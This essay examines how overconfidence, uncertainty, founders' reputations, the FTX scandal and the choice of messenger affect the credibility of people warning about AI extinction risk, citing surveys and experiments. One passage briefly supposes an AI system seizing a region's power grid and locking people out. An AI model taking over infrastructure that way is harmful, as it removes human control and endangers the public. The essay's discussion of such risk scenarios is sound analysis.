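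*Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), by Mayiwar and colleagues, repeated one of the six studies in Anderson's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. It confirmed that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident, but the link was weak. People one standard deviation higher in desire for status were, on average, 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident. This supports Anderson's account of why people become overconfident, but it does not test whether overconfidence then earns them status, which is what matters to an advocate. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this one replication as a success on its page for Anderson's paper, and a reader could easily take that as support for the whole theory.

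A confident speaker can lose more credibility after a mistake than a less confident one. Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun, Barbara Spellman and Reid Hastie tested this with college students in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to The Psychologist, the students judged two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. They initially believed the confident witness more, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they believed the less confident one more. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something and still be wrong.

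The students seemed to care about calibration, the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people trusted witnesses who had been justified in their beliefs, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Judging calibration takes some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children of five and six did not. Adults also found it harder to use calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. A confident speaker may therefore impress someone half-watching a video on a phone more easily than a juror.

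But some overconfident people get away with their mistakes. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident group members did not end up with lower status than members who saw themselves accurately, even after everyone had learned how well each member had done. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, tried to reconcile this with the research on witnesses. They noticed that the witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the group members had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture.

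In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisers. At first, they preferred the confident person, whether that person showed confidence through words or manner. After learning how each had performed, they thought less of the person who had been overconfident in words than of the cautious one. They still preferred the person who had shown overconfidence only through manner, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that turned out false.

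Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. If someone says they are 95% sure, everyone can see later that they were too sure, but someone who only speaks loudly has not committed to a number. Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, said in a university release published by Medical Xpress (2018) that any confident forecast leaves the forecaster some room for denial. But he said that Ken Adelman, a former US official, left himself almost none when he predicted that the war in Iraq would be a "cakewalk", because a single death is enough to dispute that word.

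An advocate who wanted only to protect their reputation could take this as advice to sound certain and avoid making claims that people can check. That would be bad for the audience, who need such claims to judge whom to trust.

### Admitting uncertainty

Advocates may worry that admitting what they do not know will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020). Participants read about topics such as unemployment and immigration. Some saw a figure on its own, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with only a statement that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

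People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the figures and the source, mostly when it was expressed in words rather than numbers. A range shows how wrong a figure might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess. However, statisticians had measured these figures, and nobody can calculate a comparable range for the chance of human extinction because there is no sample to base it on.

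*The Effect of Seeing Scientists as Intellectually Humble on Trust in Scientists and Their Research*, by Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2024), reports five studies with 2,034 people. Participants trusted a scientist more, and were more likely to believe the scientist's research, when the scientist was described as willing to admit ignorance and change their mind. In most of these studies, somebody else described the scientist as humble. That is easier to believe than a speaker's own claim to be humble, which is a kind of boast.

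### Three ways of stating the same fear

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), a personal blog post, compares three very different warnings about AI. Posters from the protest group Stop AI read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote a long, careful post that gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year AI would stop readers from living normally. That figure includes being dead, being enslaved and suffering from the wider damage, so it covers much more than extinction.

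Wennerberg thought only the protesters had made it obvious they meant what they said, while Hubinger sounded as if he was sharing a fun fact and Shlegeris had buried the danger under dry qualifications. Wennerberg argued that most people would be terrified if they believed there was a 10% chance of extinction next year, so a calm speaker makes listeners wonder whether the belief is real. This is one reader's reaction, but the experiments on uncertainty could not have detected it, because people don't expect a statistician presenting unemployment figures to sound frightened.

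The three wordings affect the two parts of credibility differently. The poster leaves little doubt that the protesters are sincere, but doesn't show that they know anything about AI. Shlegeris's post shows that he has thought hard about the question, but its tone may make people doubt that he is afraid. Hubinger's sentence is short and contains a number, which the experiments on uncertainty suggest is helpful. But "more than 10%" gives only a lower bound, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 90% could both say it.

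The wordings also differ in how much credibility the speaker loses if disaster does not come. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of disaster over some period at *p*, and a listener thinks it equally likely that this figure is right or that there is no danger at all. If the period passes safely, the listener should then give the speaker's figure a (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) chance of being right, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

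| What the speaker said | Chance the listener should now give to the speaker's figure |
|---|---|
| 95% within ten years | 5% |
| 10% within ten years | 47% |
| 20% within one year | 44% |
| 20% a year, for ten years in a row | 10% |

If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, a speaker who was nearly certain and gave a date loses almost all credibility, while one who gave it a 10% chance loses almost none. Someone who repeated a warning of a 20% chance every year for ten years would end up not much better off than the near-certain speaker. The Stop AI poster gives no date, and neither does the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also includes a condition, so the passing of time alone cannot refute either of them. But few people calculate how much credibility a speaker should lose, and many will remember only that somebody said AI would kill everyone and that it didn't.

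Smaller mistakes can damage credibility much sooner. The confident witness lost credibility about the accident because of an error about something else that day, and an advocate who is certain about extinction could likewise lose credibility by misreporting what an AI system did last month. A good record on smaller forecasts might help for the same reason. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a system able to match an employee of an AI lab will arrive in 2027. Listeners will be able to check that forecast, which they could never do with a prediction of extinction.

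### Are the percentages invented?

Some critics think that nobody should put a percentage on the risk of an AI disaster. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, a writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, complained that AI researchers were assigning probabilities to things they had no framework for. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had been exchanging estimates from under 10% to over 50%, and the writer asked where on earth these came from. The writer compared the exercise to a late-night dormitory argument and to start-up founders' pitches promising enormous profits. The writer also agreed with the AI critic Gary Marcus that most of these people knew very little about the fields from which they expected the disaster to come.

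The complaint is fair as a point about evidence. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, people can check how often it rained on other days with that forecast. Hubinger's 10% has no such record and cannot get one. A listener who thinks the two figures are equally well supported has misunderstood Hubinger's, and speakers make that misunderstanding more likely when they give a number without explanation.

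A speaker who avoids numbers still has to judge how likely an event is, and vague words make that judgement harder to see. In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, who helped to found intelligence analysis at the CIA, reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

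The AI researchers' estimates are about as far apart as those of Kent's colleagues. That spread is useful information, which the public would not have if everyone had just said that the risk was serious, though the writer at Talking Points Memo saw it as a sign that the numbers were worthless. Estimates with dates let critics be precise too, because a critic can judge the timing of a risk separately from its severity only if the person giving the warning has said something about both. Marcus, for example, thought that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do anytime soon, but he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the leading labs plausible and disturbing.

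The writer at Talking Points Memo preferred to discuss disasters people can picture, such as an AI system that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks everyone out. Engineers can discuss how likely that is and how they would regain control. Advocates could similarly set out the steps they expect to lead to extinction, so that experts on power grids or viruses can say which steps are implausible. They could still give a percentage for the risk, as long as they called it a personal judgement and said which events would raise or lower it. Listeners could then check whether advocates changed the figure when one of those events happened.

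## How does a founder's image affect trust in the movement?

A boast or an overconfident mistake lowers people's opinion of the speaker. Multifoliaterose feared that dislike of Yudkowsky would spread to the cause. For that to happen, people have to know who the founder is, think badly of them, and know which movement they belong to. Two men's careers since 2022 help show how often all three happen. Yudkowsky became much better known in 2023. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had given effective altruism a great deal of money and publicity, though he had not founded it. His company collapsed in late 2022, exposing a huge fraud.

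### Yudkowsky's manner and his arguments

In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He told TIME (2023) that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but that people listened, so he did more. He appeared on other podcasts, including one hosted by the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw, and gave a TED talk. In March his article for TIME called for a complete halt to developing powerful AI, under international agreements that would let governments destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article came up at a White House press briefing.

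By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book in September 2025, Yudkowsky had changed his appearance. *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, reports that he cut his long beard and replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap, which he called "a result of observer feedback". At a fan's suggestion, he also removed his erotic fantasy novel from Amazon so that it wouldn't put off readers of the new book.

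The journalist wrote that Yudkowsky could be arrogant and abrasive, and that some of his followers wanted a more polished spokesperson. But the journalist gave other reasons for disagreeing with him. He thought researchers might still learn to control powerful AI, governments had essentially no chance of agreeing to stop it, and its benefits would seem too obvious to give up. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%, while Yudkowsky had told him at their first meeting that AI was 99.5% likely to kill him. The journalist also suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares deserved some credit for saying plainly what they believed.

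The journalist who profiled Yudkowsky had interviewed him several times over some months and could judge the arguments separately from the man. Someone who sees a short clip has much less to go on besides the hat. But the profile links his reputation as "an extremist or a crank" to his blunt predictions of doom, which stay the same whatever he wears. Nobody seems to have measured whether his new look made anyone trust him more.

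Yudkowsky resisted the profile at first because he thinks rational people should care about ideas rather than personalities. His opponents still treat him as the face of the movement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument they could answer, though they wrote that it does have "a central figure". They responded to his and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard argument. That choice is reasonable, but readers who find the book unconvincing may conclude that the whole community is wrong, including researchers who worry about AI for other reasons. A founder's weak arguments can therefore hurt the cause even if people like the founder.

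### When advocates don't follow their own advice

Listeners have better reason to doubt advocates who act as though they don't believe their own warnings than to doubt Yudkowsky because of his hat, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested how such behavior affects credibility in online experiments published in 2016. They asked Americans to consider energy-saving advice from a climate researcher, and varied what participants learned about the researcher's carbon footprint. People found the researcher less credible when the footprint was large, and were less willing to cut their own energy use.

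In 2019 the same team reported that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the policies the researcher recommended. A carbon tax works equally well whoever recommends it, so this is direct experimental evidence that people's judgement of a person can affect their judgement of a policy. The team also found that people who had reduced a large footprint regained much of their lost credibility. However, participants responded to imaginary researchers and reported what they intended to do. They were also told about the footprint, whereas most people who hear a climate scientist on the radio don't know how often that scientist flies.

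These results suggest that advocates should worry more about hypocrisy than about eccentricity. A MIRI spokesperson, for example, told TIME that the organization does not match employees' retirement savings because it expects AI to change the future so much, for better or worse, that ordinary retirement planning is pointless. Someone who finds this absurd can still see that MIRI means what it says. Bankman-Fried's conduct, by contrast, badly contradicted his message.

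### What the public made of the FTX scandal

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said he was making money to give it away. FTX collapsed over about ten days in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. His case is a strong test of whether a famous supporter's disgrace can ruin a movement's reputation with the public.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that works closely with effective altruist organisations, had surveyed the American public seven months earlier. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* (2022) reports that the group asked people who said they had heard of the movement to explain what it was, to check whether they really had. A lenient standard required only a hint of the main ideas, while a strict one required a clear reference to those ideas or to people connected with the movement. The group repeated the exercise after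 the scandal in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) and in two waves of a larger survey, *Pulse* (2024) and *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025).

| Date of survey | Say they have heard of effective altruism | Pass the lenient check | Pass the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
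| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The scandal clearly did not make effective altruism famous. Measured awareness even fell, but small differences between percentages this low are hard to interpret, and Rethink Priorities considered the 2023 results roughly in line with the earlier ones. Checking whether respondents have really heard of the movement matters a great deal. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 22% of Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism, which would mean that tens of millions of people could have connected it with the fraud. But 8% of people in the *Pulse* surveys said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink Priorities had made up.

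Most of the few people who knew the movement still liked it. According to *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who passed the strict check felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. Among those who passed the lenient check, 70% felt positive and 22% felt negative. In 2025, 65–70% felt positive and 20–28% felt negative, depending on the check. This was no reliable change from 2024.

In 2025, people who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower than people who had not, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 under the strict check (4.5 against 5.5 under the lenient one). Only about 1% of the 5,600 respondents would have passed the strict check, so that comparison probably rests on a few dozen people. In 2024, nine of 4,890 respondents alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine felt negative about effective altruism, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. Mentioning the scandal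 was enough to pass the strict check, which helps explain why the strict group looked more hostile than the lenient one.

This doesn't show that the scandal turned those nine people against the movement. Rethink Priorities pointed out that they might have already disliked it and been glad of a concrete example. When a reader asked about the 2025 results, Elsey replied that most people with a negative view under the lenient standard had heard of FTX. He warned against concluding that the movement's admirers would change their minds if they learned about FTX, because some of the critics may have encountered effective altruism only through the scandal.

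People who had never heard of effective altruism read a short description of it that named no supporters. In 2024, 64% of them responded positively and 9% negatively, and in 2025 the figures were 57% and 7%. Bankman-Fried probably didn't cause the fall in positive responses, because these people didn't know he was connected to the movement, and fewer people had heard of him in 2025 than in 2024. His fraud may have damaged effective altruism's reputation, but it didn't stop concern about AI from spreading. After the scandal, the share of Americans who did not worry about AI at all fell from 27% in April 2023 to 19% in mid-2024.

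Early evidence collected in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) gives little sign that students were harder hit, even though the movement recruits at universities. Of the 233 students who had encountered effective altruism in a survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. In a separate survey of university group organisers in May 2023, only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

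A commenter objected that these questions would miss many students who had heard about the fraud and thought less of the movement. Someone who joined a mailing list in 2021 would give that as where they first heard of effective altruism, even if the fraud later put them off. The 13 students are therefore better evidence that FTX had not become the main thing people knew about effective altruism than that it had done little harm. The commenter suggested asking students directly whether they had concerns about the movement.

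### Why the movement's own members lost trust

Members reacted much more strongly than the public. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 1,312 people in the movement, surveyed about the scandal in December 2022, rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Memory can exaggerate a change like this, but satisfaction also fell after the news broke in the movement's annual survey, which had opened before the scandal.

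The researchers called the drop significant but small. Several readers disagreed that it was small. One pointed out that unhappy people tend to leave a movement and stop answering its surveys, so scores mostly run from 7 to 9.5, and a drop of half a point is a large part of that range. In a further analysis of 951 people who had given both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before, 53% felt the same and 4% were more satisfied. Two thirds of those who were less satisfied had dropped by a single point.

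Respondents were disappointed mainly with people and organisations. The scandal had given 58% of them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about its community and norms, 48% about the leaders of those organisations, and only 25% about its principles. Nearly a third (31%) had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, not counting anyone employed by FTX or its sister company Alameda. So Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged trust in leaders who had not committed it, while most members still believed in the ideas.

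Few people know of both Bankman-Fried and effective altruism, which limits how much his fraud can affect the public's trust in the movement. In 2025, about 20% of American adults said they had heard of him, but only 1 to 2% had any real idea what effective altruism was. Even if all of those who did blamed the movement for the fraud, the effect would hardly register in a national poll. But nearly all of the movement's members knew about him, and they kept discussing the scandal for months.

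Members also had trust to lose, unlike people who had never heard of the movement's leaders. They could reasonably ask whether those leaders should have spotted the fraud or kept more distance from the founder's money. One member wrote in mid-2023 that it was the leaders' response that had weakened his trust. He had expected them to take charge, explain what would change and then change it, but several had stopped communicating, citing legal reasons. On his account, some of the damage came from how the movement handled the scandal, which its leaders could have controlled.

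Higher expectations may have made this worse. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that people react more negatively to unethical behaviour by a nonprofit than by a business, because they expect nonprofits to be more moral. People who devote their careers to doing good at a movement's urging presumably expect even more of it.

In the survey, the most involved members worried more than others about the central organisations and their leaders, but less about the principles. Members who gave higher priority to existential risks and other long-term causes were less concerned on every question. That should reassure people who work on existential risk, although the survey could not include anyone who had already left the movement over these concerns.

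Satisfaction did not recover over the following year. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, found an average of 6.77 in a survey run from December 2023 to January 2024, compared with 6.99 shortly after the scandal. Other upsetting events had happened in between, so the lower score can't be blamed entirely on FTX. The scandal also hurt the movement in a way unrelated to image. Fundraisers said that by far the biggest effect on funding was that Bankman-Fried's own foundation stopped giving. They also said that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying for movement-building, and a few others had given more to make up for the loss.

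Most Americans who had heard of Bankman-Fried could not have named the movement he supported, whereas almost everyone in Britain knows that Oxfam is a charity. Scandals at ordinary charities therefore show what can happen when the public does recognise the connection. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, asks people to rate their trust in charities out of ten. The average fell from 6.7 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016, as newspapers exposed aggressive fundraising by large charities and the well-known charity Kids Company collapsed. It was 5.5 by mid-2018, a few months after The Times reported that Oxfam staff in Haiti had paid for sex, and had recovered to 6.2 by 2020. These polls can't prove that the scandals caused the falls, and the Oxfam scandal seems to have added little to the earlier fall.

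### Do longtermists manage their image?

A movement can also lose trust by looking too concerned with its reputation. Longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a moral priority, is a common argument for working on existential risk. In Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022), the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, told readers to be cautious about how supporters present the view, because they think so much about marketing. Bankman-Fried was still funding longtermist work at the time.

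The best evidence is a 2019 EA Forum post by William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In it he compared two definitions of longtermism. The weaker was an ethical view particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well, and the stronger was the view that long-run outcomes should concern us most. MacAskill thought the stronger view was probably right and had first proposed using it as the definition. He came to favour the weaker one because it appealed to many more people, including policymakers, and because the movement could achieve most of its aims if the public accepted the long-run future as one important priority.

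Torres also asked why MacAskill says almost nothing in *What We Owe the Future*, his book for general readers, about the digital people who might live in computer simulations. MacAskill had co-written a 2021 paper estimating that our galaxy could hold around 10<sup>45</sup> of them, and a larger possible future population strengthens the case for longtermism. Torres suspected that he had left them out because they would sound too strange. Torres was similarly suspicious of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, the same odds as Russian roulette. Torres thought Ord had picked a figure alarming enough to attract money but not so high that people would give up.

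MacAskill answered some of this. When someone on Reddit asked about digital minds, he said he had wanted to discuss them but had run out of space, and linked to a paper on them that Bostrom had co-written. In a radio interview, he said critics were attacking a straw man. He had also given his reasons for the weaker definition on a public website, where Torres could read them, which he would probably not have done if he were trying to hide the stronger view.

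These answers rebut the charge of secrecy better than the charge of marketing. Few people who buy a popular book will look up its author's old forum posts, so most readers would not learn that he held a more demanding view than the one he was asking them to accept. Still, he believed the weaker claim, and asking people to accept only part of what you believe isn't deceiving them. Torres's claims about the digital people and the one-in-six estimate are much less convincing, because they depend on guesses about motives. An estimate can be memorable and still be sincerely held, and Ord presents this one in his book as his own rough judgement.

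Marketing backfired on the movement in one case that its own members acknowledge. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, at first heavily promoted "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the money. MacAskill later wrote that this was partly a marketing strategy, since the idea was simple and controversial enough to attract journalists, and that promoting it so heavily may have been a mistake. Bankman-Fried then became the most famous person who claimed to be earning to give. The 2023 review of the evidence on FTX includes a guess that people were more likely to be put off by the movement's association with earning to give and the technology industry than by the fraud itself.

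### How many people have heard of the founders?

Most Americans don't know the founders' names, though people who say that founders determine a movement's reputation usually do. In the 2025 survey, Elsey and Moss found that 20% claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried, 18% of OpenAI's Sam Altman and 12% of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, who has promoted effective altruism. MacAskill and Bostrom got 1% to 2%, about the same as a person the researchers had invented. No published poll seems to have asked about Yudkowsky.

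Recognition of company heads appears higher in polls that ask about it differently. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of adults, when asked their opinion of Altman, said they were not familiar with him. The other 69% did not say this, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 18% who picked him from a list of names a year earlier. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 50% were not familiar with Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another 24% had no view of him either way.

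Low recognition is normal for people known mainly for their ideas. Only 25% of American adults said in a 2026 poll that they could name a living scientist, according to Research!America's *Can You Name A Living Scientist?*, and some of them named Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018.

A well-known person's reputation can affect trust in a movement only if people connect the two. In the 2022 survey, 11.2% of Americans said they had heard of the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments inspired effective altruism, but many probably knew him for his work on animals or his controversial views on disability. One commenter on the survey had met people who refused to have anything to do with effective altruism because it was "led by a eugenicist". Another had learned of Singer through protests about his views on disability, went out of curiosity to hear him speak, and was surprised by what he said.

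Founders have much more influence on the small number of people who do know them. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. The journalist who profiled Yudkowsky regularly meets AI company employees who say, a little sheepishly, that his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their career choice. These people's opinions can reach the public through the companies they run and the articles they write, even if the public never hears Yudkowsky's name.

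National polls include too few people from groups close to effective altruism, such as machine-learning researchers and technology workers in the San Francisco area, to show what those groups think of it. In 2023 a reader asked whether anyone planned to survey them, since they might think much worse of the movement after the FTX scandal than either its members or the general public. One of the people who had collected the evidence replied that he knew of no such plan. He and his co-authors had heard claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by the scandal, which they called plausible but had no figures to check. One of them guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's dramas.

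## Which messengers are believed?

Most people who hear a warning about AI don't recognise the name of the person giving it, so they have to judge the speaker by their job. A scientist, a company head, a former employee and one signatory among hundreds can give the same warning, but listeners will assume different things about what each knows and stands to gain.

### How much people trust AI scientists and companies

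Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust other scientists. Dror Walter and colleagues reported this in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, after surveying thousands of people between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated scientists on five-point scales, where higher scores are better. The scores below come from ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*.

| What people rated | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
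|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56–3.60 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19–3.22 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85–2.93 |

A score of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the average American neither trusts nor distrusts AI scientists. AI scientists score lowest on unintended consequences, and people who rate them low there already agree with part of what the advocates say. These people may distrust AI scientists as builders but still believe one who says the work is dangerous. A rating of the whole profession doesn't show whether they make that exception.

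Politics has little to do with what people think of AI scientists, which gives them one advantage over climate scientists. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate science, but only 2–7% for AI.

Technology bosses are widely distrusted on AI. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine of them to handle AI responsibly. According to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp. It was about 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and 75% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei's well-known warnings about the dangers of AI don't seem to have helped him. But half of American adults don't know who he is, so many of these young people were probably reacting to his job. Campaigners who ran focus groups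 dropped company heads from their script.

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

### An experiment in which the messenger hardly mattered

The choice of messenger doesn't always change how people respond. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a 2025 discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested this with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet, describing either the energy AI can save or the energy it uses. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

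The favourable text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The unfavourable text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points. Ratings therefore depended heavily on the content and very little on the messenger. Of the many outcomes measured, only interest in an AI-enabled fridge differed significantly by messenger. The favourable text increased it more when a scientist was the source (p = 0.036), but with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

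This is decent evidence that a claim loses little credibility when a journalist reports it. But the news outlet in the experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions rested on the same expertise, and neither messenger had anything obvious to gain. The source did matter in the 1951 experiment with the submarine article, where nearly everyone trusted Oppenheimer and almost nobody trusted *Pravda*.

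The experiment also didn't test a company head, someone who had just resigned, or a list of signatories as the messenger. Its subject was electricity use, which engineers can measure. Readers have much more reason to ask who is speaking when the claim is that AI might kill everyone. The null result therefore doesn't show that the choice of messenger is unimportant for existential-risk advocates.

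### Warnings against the speaker's interest

Listeners notice whether a speaker had a reason to say something else. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this in 1978 with a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some participants were told that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others were told that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. The speech changed more minds when people did not expect it from that speaker or in front of that audience.

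Eagly and her colleagues explained this with two kinds of bias that listeners look for. A speaker has a knowledge bias if their background has distorted their view of the facts, and a reporting bias if they know the facts but won't state them honestly. A businessman who criticises a polluter to other businessmen probably has neither, so listeners conclude that the pollution must be real.

Speaking against one's interest can even make up for a bad reputation. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

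### Is a company head's warning an admission or an advertisement?

People disagree about whether the head of an AI company is a credible messenger. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Some people compare this to a car manufacturer saying that its cars might explode, which most people would believe because the manufacturer would lose money by saying so. Others think such warnings make Amodei money.

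A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. As an invented example, a listener puts the chance of serious danger from AI at 10%, and believes the head of an AI company would give a warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 40%. If warnings were good for business, the company head might give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, and the estimate should then rise only to about 13%. If warnings do serve as advertising, listeners have a reason to discount them and look for other evidence, but that gives them no reason to think AI is safe.

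The best version of the charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch comes from Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, a commentary for Fortune. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real. But he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market flotations on a business model that is still speculative, and that to justify the money they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, it can surely handle some work emails. On this view, the warnings help to sell the product by making it sound powerful, whether or not the speaker intends it.

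The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and that the press therefore assumes these men know best about the dangers too. He thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves. In Eagly's terms, Ball is accusing them of knowledge bias, which people can have even when they are sincere.

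Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If fear were mainly a sales technique, you'd expect executives to sound alarmed in public and calm in private. However, the public has only Coxon's word for what people told him privately.

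Some people who sell AI hate the warnings, which is probably more telling. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers".

Business people didn't react to Coxon's resignation as they would to a good advertisement, either. The Wall Street Journal collected some of their reactions in a story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *America's great AI freakout has begun*. A man who sells compliance software to medical device makers said about half of his customers had raised anxieties about AI that week. An investor who talked to about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event found that none of them took the threat to humanity seriously. These are anecdotes, though, and people who invest in AI companies might react differently.

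In the IZA experiment, unfavourable texts lowered people's stated intention to use AI by about 9 points. This is some indirect evidence, but it doesn't really test Serazio's idea, because a text about pollution doesn't make AI sound powerful. A proper test would tell some potential customers or investors that AI might destroy humanity and compare their purchases with those of people who weren't told.

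Ghaffary reports in the Bloomberg article *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics also accuse technology leaders of presenting themselves as the best stewards of a dangerous technology, or of wanting regulation that benefits them. This version of the charge is harder to answer, because a frightened public that buys less AI could still give the companies the rules they want. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that their calls for regulation are earnest, but they would say so whether or not it was true. Critics could learn more by checking whether the rules these companies support would cost them more than they would cost smaller rivals.

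### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he called for more coordination between the companies and suggested they might need to stop improving their models for a while.

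He also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026). He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares makes it hard to believe he was trying to profit from Anthropic's success. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, and if Serazio is right that doom sells, the warning could have made those more valuable.

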